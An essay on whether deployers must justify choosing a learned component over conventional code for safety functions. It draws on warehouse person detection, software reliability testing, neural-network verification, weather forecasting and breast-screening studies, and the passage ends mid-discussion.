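# Should deployers have to justify using a learned component instead of conventional code?

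## The choice between learned components and conventional code

Many machines depend on software to keep people from harm, and engineers can produce that software in two ways. They can write conventional code, which sets out explicit rules or equations for what the machine does, whether a person or an AI writes it. Or they can use a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training a model, typically a neural network, on data. In a hybrid design, a learned component and conventional code share one function, each with a defined role. The dispute is over whether the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use and answers for that use, should have a duty to justify, meaning a requirement to show before doing so why it chose a learned component over the alternatives.

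For example, a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk must stop before it hits anyone. Option A is a laser scanner with programmed stop zones. Option B is a camera that feeds images to a neural network trained to detect people. Option C uses both. The network might slow the truck when it detects a person some way off, while the scanner stops the truck when anything comes close.

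Option B has moved beyond the laboratory. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a camera sensor, certified at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. These levels grade how reliable a safety function must be. All About Industries' *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes a stereo camera with person-classifying software from SICK, which also makes safety laser scanners.

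### Where the behaviour comes from

An engineer can follow every step of option A. SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) describes the process. The scanner sends out a pulse of light, times the reflection and calculates the distance from the speed of light. A rotating mirror repeats this in a flat plane around the vehicle to give an outline of the surroundings, and engineers draw a protective field on that outline. If an object appears inside the field on enough successive sweeps, the scanner's output switches off and the truck stops. Requiring more sweeps reduces false stops from dust or welding sparks but lengthens the reaction time, so the field has to be larger.

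How far the scanner's field must reach depends mainly on the truck's stopping distance, which is the braking distance plus the distance the truck covers while the scanner and then the safety controller respond. Some of these quantities come from test runs, so conventional code uses data too. But an engineer chose the rule, and the measurements only supply values for quantities the engineer can name, such as the braking distance or a response time.

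For option B, developers collect images instead of writing such a rule. They mark the people in the images and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the marks. If the finished network misses a worker who has bent down to tie a shoe, the likely cause is that most people in the training images were standing or walking, and no faulty line of code explains the miss.

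A learned component is harder to predict than conventional code because nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will return for a new image. This matters in a warehouse, where a camera hardly ever records the same image twice. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, instead contrast deterministic systems, which give identical outputs for identical inputs, with probabilistic ones. That contrast is not quite right, because a network whose weights no longer change also returns the same result for the same image every time, apart from small hardware effects. They argue more convincingly that the established safety standards for machinery assume behaviour that engineers can specify in full.

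A specification states what a component must do, precisely enough that someone can check the component against it. For the scanner, one sentence is nearly enough: stop the truck when an object appears in this field on this many sweeps in a row. For the network, the specification would have to describe what a person looks like to a camera, including a person behind a large box or in a fire-protection suit. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, find it paradoxical that machine learning is particularly useful where no exact specification is possible, and their example is the question "what defines a human?" On their account, the training data then represent the specification. Developers can partly make up for the missing specification by writing down the conditions of use, such as the lighting, the dust in the air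 and how fast people walk, and by collecting images to match, but this still does not define a person.

Learned components include more than neural networks. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021), an industrial case study, found that one laser-based detector without deep learning trailed two deep-learning detectors by only 2% and 4% on peak F1, a score that combines missed people and false detections. The researchers ran this detector "without retraining", which implies that someone had trained it earlier. It is also a learned component, though a less demanding one, so the result does not show conventional code nearly matching AI.

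### One function, several ways to build it

Options A and B differ in both sensor and software, and arguments about AI in safety tend to conflate the two, although they are easy to separate. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that stops for obstacles without having to recognise what they are. Its software groups the measured points in front of the vehicle into clusters, tracks each cluster with a model that assumes constant velocity, and checks for a collision using the object's predicted movement, the forklift's speed and deceleration, and a minimum safety distance. The forklift's engineers got obstacle detection to work with either a stereo camera or lidar, a laser sensor that here measures in three dimensions. They judged lidar safer because of its wider field of view, which is a property of the sensor and not the software. So a deployer who finds that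 a laser with written rules performs better than a camera with a network cannot yet tell how much of the difference is due to the network.

The forklift also shows why conventional code can do a job that seems to need recognition. A truck that reliably stops for every object in its path also stops for people, so its engineers never have to define a person. In exchange, they accept that the truck will also stop for a stray pallet.

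Some applications need a system that can tell people from other moving objects. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project on robot arms in factories, aims to slow the arm when a person comes near but keep it at full speed when a driverless vehicle passes. The project uses a learned detector to tell the two apart, with conventional motion detection as an extra layer. Whether conventional code "can do the job" therefore depends heavily on how the deployer defines the job. A warehouse that asks for a truck that stops for people can still consider a conventional scanner, but asking for one that stops only for people nearly commits it to a learned component before it has compared the options.

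Field results are also mixed. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes several methods of detecting pedestrians for an orchard vehicle. One lidar method looked for the reflective strips on high-visibility vests as a simple proxy for a person. It worked well at short range, but it cannot work when something covers the strips. A classifier that sorted whole camera images by whether they contained a person seemed to work on test data but did less well in the field. A different network, which outlines each person in the image, worked well, and its measured performance was high compared with the lidar methods. These orchard results may not apply to warehouses, but the two camera methods performed differently enough within the same project that "camera with AI" seems too broad a category to support or oppose.

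### Safety-relevant functions and the people who answer for them

A function is safety-relevant if its failure can injure people or remove a protection against injury. This depends on how the function is used, whatever the technology. If a camera network counts pallets, an error means a recount, but if the same network stops the truck, an error can crush a foot. For the truck, the dangerous error is missing a person, while a needless stop mostly wastes time. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber-security agencies of the United States and Australia, warn in guidance for operators of critical infrastructure that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error.

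It is not always obvious beforehand which functions belong on the list. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion article in a trade magazine, describes a 2018 incident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent and the fumes put 24 workers in hospital. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what it was carrying. Handling a parcel is ordinary logistics unless its contents can poison people, and the organisation that runs the building is best placed to know what the parcels contain.

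That organisation, the deployer, often did not build the system. The developer of option B knows which images went into training, how people labelled them and where the network failed in tests, and can retrain it. The deployer knows the blind corners and what its staff wear, and controls how fast the truck goes and whether people walk in that aisle. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, states that developers often have no information about how others will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer did not consider. The safety standard for driverless trucks already reflects some of this by setting requirements for the user as well as the manufacturer and counting the facility as part of the system, as Process Online explains.

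A duty to justify is awkward because the deployer has to answer for the choice while the developer holds most of the evidence about the learned component. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details of AI features. They also note that some industrial devices now arrive with AI built in, so a deployer can end up running a learned component without having chosen one. A developer who doubts the network can consider writing something else, whereas a warehouse operator can usually only compare what is on sale.

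### Three strengths of duty

People who call for a duty to justify may have any of three requirements in mind, and the practical difference between them is large.

The mildest duty is to record a comparison. The warehouse writes down that it considered a scanner, a camera and a combination of the two, and gives the reasons for its choice. It can choose the camera because it was cheaper and still comply, as long as the record is honest. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is close to this but somewhat favours the established option. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) likewise has organisations take "viable non-AI alternative systems" into account.

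If deployers have to show that the learned option is better, the camera must outperform the scanner, not just match it, on some agreed measure, such as the number of people it misses.

A duty to use conventional code unless it cannot do the job is usually the strictest requirement, because it can rule out a learned component that performs better. If the scanner stops the truck in time for everyone who could be in its path, the warehouse must use the scanner, even though the network might have detected people sooner and avoided hours of needless stops. The duty is less strict where no conventional option can do the job. Sonair, which sells a competing ultrasonic sensor, points out that the common flat laser scanners cannot detect people or obstacles above or below a single plane. If this ruled out every conventional option at a site, the duty would allow the network without anyone having shown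 that it does any better in those cases. A rule-maker who wants that shown has to require it separately.

Supporting one of these duties does not commit someone to the others. Records are worth having if they make deployers think and let an investigator see later what the deployer knew, and neither benefit depends on which technology is safer. Requiring proof that a learned component is better makes sense only where someone can run a fair comparative test. Preferring conventional code even when it performs somewhat worse depends on a further premise, that being able to inspect and verify written rules has value that test scores don't measure. Someone could accept the case for records but reject that premise, perhaps for fear of keeping safer cameras off trucks. Conversely, a regulator convinced that scanners should come first could write that into a rule without requiring records from each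 warehouse.

Positions on this question are easily confused, as two examples show. The ACLU, the American civil-liberties organisation, commented on a draft of NIST's framework, asking for more guidance on whether to build or deploy AI systems at all, including how to consider non-AI alternatives. That is a call for deployers to consider alternatives, and it doesn't establish a preference for conventional code. The article in EHS Today goes further than a duty to justify. It holds that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, so no justification would make that use acceptable.

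### The baseline

A deployer needs a baseline to compare the learned component against, which can be conventional code, a human process or doing nothing. For a truck that uses a learned component to detect people on camera, the baseline might be the same truck with a scanner, a forklift with a driver, or an existing machine left without any detection of people. The same component can do well against one baseline and badly against another. The truck might hit fewer people than human drivers do but detect fewer people than it would with a scanner.

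Much public argument switches between baselines without saying so. The article in EHS Today compares AI with a safety layer that has defined, verifiable logic. Invanta reports installations where fencing, laser systems or radar "were not sufficient", so the realistic alternative at those sites may have been a hazard with weaker protection or none. Kurzidem and colleagues start from safety cages, light barriers and robots that run more slowly than they could, and hope largely for more flexibility and efficiency. All three positions could be right. The familiar claim that machines make fewer mistakes than tired people compares machines with humans, so it has no bearing on whether a scanner would do better still.

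The human baseline is also the hardest to measure. NIST says that managing the risk of systems meant to augment or replace human activity requires some baseline for comparison, but that this is difficult to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform tasks differently. A forklift driver, for example, habitually slows at blind corners and makes eye contact with a colleague before moving off, and a network's detection rate doesn't measure anything equivalent. A fair comparison would probably have to use outcomes, such as injuries over the same amount of work, but a warehouse won't have that data for a truck it hasn't yet installed. Doing nothing is a much easier baseline to beat, since almost any working camera will detect more people than no camera. If a rule demands an improvement without naming the baseline, deployers have a strong incentive to compare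 the system with doing nothing.

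## The case for a duty: less can be shown about a learned component

Someone can support a duty to justify learned components without believing they are more dangerous than conventional code, because the usual argument is about evidence. Before the warehouse truck starts work, its engineers can show more about the scanner's stop rule than about the camera's network. On this view, a deployer who chooses the option with weaker evidence owes an explanation. The strength of this argument depends on how much weaker the evidence is.

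### How engineers check written code

Engineers start from the specification, which for the scanner is little more than its one-sentence stop rule. They break this into smaller requirements, such as how quickly the output has to switch off, and link each one to the lines of code that implement it. They can then use the links to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for.

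People who did not write the code then review it. Testers run it against each requirement and measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed, to find the parts that have never run. For small critical programs, engineers sometimes also prove that the code meets its specification for every possible input. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that real computer systems are too complex for testing alone, so safety standards also require engineers to show that each stage of the design is faithful to the one before it.

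Nearly all of this depends on the specification, and the camera's network does not have a complete one. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, observes that if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. The lack of a complete specification is therefore close to being the reason for using a learned component.

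Developers also can't trace a requirement to particular weights. They can link "detect people who are crouching" to a folder of images of crouching people, but the weights that help to detect those people also help to detect people who are standing. Reviewers can read the program that did the training, and the IET accepts that engineers can assure a learning algorithm against conventional standards, but reading the resulting weights tells reviewers very little. Code coverage loses most of its meaning too. Every image passes through more or less the same multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can execute almost all of the network's code.

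A programmer can fix a wrong line of code by changing that line, but a developer who finds that the network misses crouching workers has to change the data or the training. Adelard points out that this alters the network's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly before.

The label "AI" does not determine whether software can be verified. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that engineers can apply standard verification methods to most software based on symbolic AI, the older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. Those methods are hard to apply to most software produced by machine learning.

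For the trained network, engineers are left mostly with testing it as a sealed box. Those tests also show less than tests of conventional code, because a network's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, and success on two similar images does not guarantee success on an image between them. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software, but its argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can currently show such reliability except in the simplest applications. A network might miss fewer people than the scanner does without its engineers being able to show it.

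### What testing alone can show

Suppose the deployer ignores what is inside the network and just counts failures. A trial is one occasion when a person enters the truck's path, and a failure is a miss. If the network misses with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants to rule out a miss rate of p or worse, so a clean run has to be unlikely at that rate, with a chance of at most a. That means (1 − p)^n ≤ a. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives:

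n ≈ ln(1/a) / p

The tester's confidence is 1 − a, so a is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Since ln(1/a) = ln(20) is about 3, the tester needs about 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 trials without a single miss to show that the network misses fewer than 1 person in 10,000.

A large company could run 30,000 independent trials, though it is harder than it sounds. Successive video frames don't count as independent trials because they show the same person in nearly the same pose, so 17 minutes of footage at 30 frames a second isn't enough, even though it contains over 30,000 frames. The people, postures, clothing and light have to vary across trials roughly as they do in the real warehouse. If the network misses one person and the developer leaves the network unchanged, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 trials in total, with no other misses.

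For a function that runs continuously, engineers usually state a failure rate per hour, and the same formula gives the hours of failure-free operation needed to demonstrate that rate. Civil aviation uses a figure of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating the rate at 99% confidence requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, since ln(100) is about 4.6. That would take about 525,000 years on one machine, or 525 years on a thousand machines running side by side.

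A warehouse truck needs much less testing than an airliner. According to the IET, functional safety standards cover rates from one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to one per billion hours. For the least strict rate, the formula gives about 300,000 failure-free hours at 95% confidence. 100 trucks running day and night would finish that in about four months, provided people stepped in front of them as often as in normal work. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) sets a requirement ten times higher for the lowest safety integrity level, at 3 million hours, and 300 million for the strictest. It adds that practical experience shows such totals are hard to accumulate. So a lot of testing can support a modest claim about a network, but it can't feasibly support the strictest claims.

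Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit without using confidence levels. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. A failure-free record supports predictions over a period roughly as long as the record itself, and anyone who claims much more must be relying on something besides that record.

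### When a test result stops counting

All of these calculations assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and when they wrote there was no method for carrying a result from one environment to another. Thirty thousand encounters in a bright warehouse in June may be a poor guide to December, when staff wear hooded coats and low sun comes in through the loading doors. The IET lists seasonal change and ageing sensors among the reasons a network's inputs drift away from the data its developers tested it on.

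Changed conditions can make a laser scanner fail too, but its engineers can usually work out which changes matter. A new coat affects the scanner if the cloth reflects too little light, and someone can measure that on a sample before anyone wears the coat. Nobody has a complete list of the changes that matter for the network, so when conditions change, the deployer either tests it again or uses it without knowing whether it still works.

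Retraining is worse, because it replaces the network that passed the test. If the developer adds pictures of hooded coats and trains the network again, the new version may have the same product name, but its weights can differ throughout. The 30,000 trials tested the old version. They still give some reason to think that the developer's methods work, but they no longer demonstrate the miss rate of the network on the truck. A deployer who accepted a new model every month and wanted to keep making the same claim from testing alone would need 30,000 new trials every month.

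Strictly speaking, this applies to conventional code as well. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards restores confidence in it. But engineers can often confine the effect of a change in written code. If they can show that a new battery display cannot influence the braking output, the existing evidence about braking still holds. Adelard contrasts ordinary iterative development, where teams test the new features and run a set of checks on the old ones, with AI development, where a change means repeating all the tests and usually the whole training process.

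### What proofs about neural networks cover

A proof would spare the deployer the counting. Researchers have spent years building tools to prove properties of neural networks, and they compare these tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a round with eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 3,618 problems.

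Each tool receives a network, a range of inputs, a condition that the output should meet and a time limit. It has to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find one that breaks it. Most tools calculate bounds on what each layer of the network could produce from that range. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, which is one reason large networks are hard to verify.

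The networks in the 2026 round had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The upper figure is impressive, but a network's size is a poor guide to the value of a proof about it, as two kinds of problem show.

One long-standing set of verification problems uses small networks of about 13,000 parameters from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu. According to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, the networks output steering advice to keep aircraft from colliding. They take only five inputs, all physical quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, so an engineer can write a meaningful requirement. For example, the network must never report that the sky is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. A tool can then check that requirement across a whole range of situations.

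For networks that classify images, a typical property to prove is local robustness. The tool starts from one photograph of a worker and tries to prove that the network still finds the worker when every pixel is allowed to become slightly lighter or darker. A successful proof covers an enormous number of images, but they are all nearly identical, and none shows the same worker two steps to the left. To prove that the network finds anyone in the truck's path, someone would have to define the set of all images that contain a person there. That definition is the missing specification, and faster tools will not supply it.

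One set of problems in the 2026 competition suggests a possible way around this. It includes a second network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, so a few numbers can describe a whole family of scenes. In principle, the same method could describe people in a warehouse. But the proof would cover only images the generator can produce, and the deployer would have to check whether those include, for example, a worker bending behind a box.

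The tools may improve quickly. The established leader, α,β-CROWN, won in 2026, but second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The tools' answers may still be wrong, and the organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, against 10 awarded for a right one, because a false proof is worse than none. They also had to write rules for borderline cases in which rounding makes a network on a real computer behave slightly differently from the idealised network in the proof. Ladner and colleagues write that "neural network verification remains an open problem", while they call the literature on verifying traditionally designed systems wide and successful. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports the 15th round of a separate competition for tools that verify conventional programs, but most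 conventional code in use has never had a full proof.

### From weaker evidence to a duty

Weak evidence leaves open who should have to address it. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) would put the burden of proof on those who introduce the technology. They argue that the law has relied too much on reacting after AI has done harm, when the people it hurt often have little chance of redress. Under their proposal, developers of high-risk systems would have to show before deployment that their systems are secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

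The proposal suits a learned component in a safety-relevant function rather well. If nobody tests for the network's blind spots, they will come to light when it first fails to detect a worker. But Malgieri and Pasquale put the burden on developers more than on deployers, and a network could meet an accuracy requirement without anyone having considered using a scanner instead. The licence would amount to a duty to justify, in the sense used here, only if the licensing body read "appropriate" as including that comparison.

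*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions the assumption that AI products work, which much policy debate takes for granted before asking whether their use is fair or ethical. Raji and colleagues collected cases of products that did not work. Some had been given impossible tasks, others had engineering faults or broke down once in use, and some vendors had overstated what their products could do. Regulators therefore also need evidence of a learned component's promised benefit before weighing it against the risk. The cases cannot show how often AI products fail, or whether they fail more often than conventional ones, because the researchers went looking for failures. A demand for proof that a product works would apply equally to conventional products.

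Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) comes closest to asking for a comparison. It disputes the common belief that a model people can understand must be less accurate. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on tables of data with meaningful columns. For example, a short list of rules based on facts such as age and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

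These resemble the strict and mild duties for the warehouse, but the baseline is different. Rudin's interpretable models usually come from training on data, so they are learned components too, though ones that people can read. A deployer could therefore satisfy Rudin without using conventional code. The evidence from tabular data also applies poorly to camera images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin has worked on interpretable image models as well, but the claim that simpler models lose no accuracy has weaker support for images.

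Parnas goes furthest. *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) criticizes heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb that usually work but do not always give the right answer. Parnas argues that such programs create an illusion of intelligence and that people trust them more than they should, and prefers methods that engineers can show to be correct.

Taken literally, Parnas's argument applies well beyond learned components. The orchard vehicle that looked for reflective strips on vests was also following a rule of thumb. Parnas distinguishes functions that someone can specify correctly from functions that nobody can. Learned components mostly perform the second kind, as does a fair amount of conventional code. This distinction is probably a better basis for a duty to justify than the one between training and programming, though an inspector would find it much harder to apply.

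### Conventional software has the same problem

The argument from testing is awkward to use against neural networks because researchers first developed it against conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would expect to wait for one failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They would wait about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

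Butler and Finelli also ruled out two obvious alternatives. The first is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, on the theory that they will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year, that no method then available could validate such extreme reliability in complex software.

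If deployers had to justify the network because no test can show a rate of one failure per billion hours, they would also have to justify flight software already in service. Safety standards mostly avoid this problem by not requiring a measured failure rate for conventional software. Braband and Schäbe explain that the standards treat errors in such software as systematic, meaning that people built them in, and assume that the required working practices reduce them to an acceptable level. Braband and Schäbe would instead give a learned component part of the system's allowance for random dangerous failures.

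A camera supplier could fairly object that written code gets credit for good development practices, while the network gets credit only for hours of testing. There is also little evidence of how much those practices improve reliability. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of the main functional safety standard still had not agreed what reliability they could claim from following its recommended practices. They complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

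This objection defeats the claim that conventional code has a demonstrated failure rate and learned components do not. Some difference remains, though, in the grounds for trusting each one before it is tested. Those grounds matter because the 1993 calculations show that, to claim a median of a million hours before failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

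Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their later article that careful practice and proof are evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, rather than direct evidence of any particular failure rate. They call the chance that it has no faults its "probability of perfection". That probability could reasonably be high for the scanner's stop rule, a short program that several people have traced and reviewed line by line. It is zero for a network that has already missed people in its developer's own tests, so the only question is how often the network will fail. Engineers already have other reasons to be confident in the scanner, and test hours add to that confidence, whereas nearly all their confidence in the network has to come from test hours.

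This advantage has limits. A program can be free of faults and still follow a bad specification, so a perfect stop rule won't protect a worker whose arm is above the scanner's flat field of view. The advantage also shrinks as programs grow. Littlewood and Strigini mention nuclear protection systems that could in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, and contrast them with the large software systems of air traffic control. Nobody could sensibly assume that software of that size is free of faults, and a deployer may find it about as hard to vouch for as a neural network. A rule that preferred conventional code in every case would credit large programs with evidence that is available only for small ones.

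The case for a duty also depends on how reliable the function needs to be. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A camera that only has to meet the lowest safety integrity level is a plausible candidate for quantification. The amount of testing required is a weak reason to demand a justification for such a camera, because a determined supplier can do the tests. Changing conditions and retraining are better reasons, because they determine how long the reliability figure stays true.

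Adelard doubts that an AI component can match conventional software, but it accepts that a nuclear site could justify using one where it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable, as long as the operator has analysed both sides thoroughly. On that view, the operator has to justify using a learned component because the evidence about it is thin.

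## The case against a duty: what conventional code cannot do

An opponent of the duty can object that for some functions, nobody can write conventional code to compare with the learned component. For others, conventional code exists but does the job worse, and a deployer who has to justify every departure from it may stay with it anyway. An opponent can make both objections while accepting that engineers know less about a trained network than about a written stop rule.

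### Functions that nobody can specify

Recognising a pedestrian is the usual example of a task that conventional code cannot do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to write a rule for it. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all correctly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But someone in a wheelchair fails that rule, and so does someone whose head is behind a road sign. Nearly every pedestrian passes a looser rule, that pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but so do dogs and dustbins. Engineers can keep adding rules of both kinds, and some people will still meet all the loose rules but none of the strict ones.

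Defining the terms in the rules is a further problem. A camera produces a grid of brightness values, so a program that looks for legs needs a rule for finding a leg in that grid, which is no easier to write than the rule for pedestrians.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) makes "identify a pedestrian" measurable by requiring that the box the network draws around each pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A tester can check this only after a human has marked where the pedestrian is.

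Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, depend on having a specification. Weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they estimated that about half no longer apply without one. That figure assumes people can read the implementation, so it holds for conventional code as well. A pedestrian detector written by hand, as thousands of rules about outlines and proportions, would therefore lose about half of the checks that make conventional code attractive.

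Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by setting an easier task, as they do with a warehouse truck that stops for every object. Salay and Czarnecki suggest the same for cars, because engineers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They make an exception for a car that is bound to hit one of two obstacles and must identify which is the person. Speed is a more common difficulty, because a slow truck that stops for a stray pallet loses a few seconds, but a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag on a motorway endangers whoever is behind it. Stopping for every object can therefore be practical in a warehouse but not on a fast road.

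Some researchers are trying to specify less. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which set out the range of outputs the learned component might give in each actual situation. Engineers can then analyse the rest of the system against that range without defining a pedestrian. This makes the component easier to check but doesn't supply a conventional program to compare it with.

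### Weather forecasts: two working systems

Conventional code can forecast the weather, because physicists wrote the equations long ago. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a conventional model, the IFS, that solves those equations numerically, and specialists regard it as the gold standard. Since 2025 the ECMWF has also run a learned model, the AIFS. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that such models train on a series of analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere at particular times. The model learns to predict each analysis from the one before, and it makes a forecast by repeating that step on its own predictions.

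When the first version went into operation, ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. Each forecast used about a thousandth of the energy. A few months later the centre added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of likely weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% for the ensemble too, at a lower resolution than the IFS.

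The "up to 20%" figure is a best case reported by the organisation that built the model. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) independently compared the two ensembles, but only on wind speed ten metres above the ground, using forecasts for 9,246 weather stations from mid-September to the end of November 2025. The learned ensemble was worse at every lead time from one to 15 days, by around 4% on a score that penalises forecasts for being wrong and for giving too narrow or too wide a range of outcomes. Its coarser grid, about 30 km against 9 km, may explain part of the gap.

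Kocsis and Baran then corrected both sets of forecasts statistically, using recent errors at the stations, and most of the gap disappeared. The physics-based model was still clearly better for roughly the first four days and at the very end of the forecast range, but in between the two were about level. Before correction, both ensembles had done worse than a crude forecast made from the last 50 wind speeds observed at each station. So for a wind farm, the correction probably matters more than the choice between a physics-based model and a learned one.

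The test covers less than three months, and ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026. After the upgrade, ECMWF (2026) reported that the learned model was substantially better on waves in the medium range and closer to observations on snow cover.

ECMWF describes the learned model as complementing the physics-based ones, and results show that each is better at some things. The learned model (AIFS) also depends on the conventional one (IFS). Its usual training data and the starting point for each forecast are analyses, which forecasters produce by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network itself also includes some physics. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) added layers that keep its outputs within physical bounds, and found that this substantially improved its rain forecasts.

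A duty to record a comparison would have added almost no work for ECMWF, because it already runs the baseline every day and publishes the scores. Whether it could have met a duty to show that the learned model was better would have depended on whether the regulator asked about cyclones or about wind at weather stations. A duty to use conventional code unless it cannot do the job would have ruled out the AIFS, because the conventional IFS can do the job. People in the path of a cyclone would then have gone without the better track forecast.

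### Breast screening: what each study compared

People often cite mammography as proof that learned components win, but the main studies didn't compare them with conventional code.

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with an older kind of CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from ordinary American practice between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers with CAD, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that subgroup. The study was not randomized, so differences between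 clinics could have hidden a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

These systems were already partly learned, so this was not a failure of conventional code alone. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains that they described each image with features that engineers had designed by hand, and then used machine learning to classify the result.

Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019) come closest to a direct comparison of old and new systems in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*. They ran an older CAD product and a deep-learning prototype on the same 245 cases. The prototype made 69% fewer false marks, 0.29 per image against 0.92. Both systems marked all three cancers in the set. However, a system can always reduce its false marks by marking less, and three cancers are far too few to show whether the prototype would miss some as a result.

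The best evidence for AI in breast cancer screening is a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and to highlight suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

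The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial's aim was only to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did.

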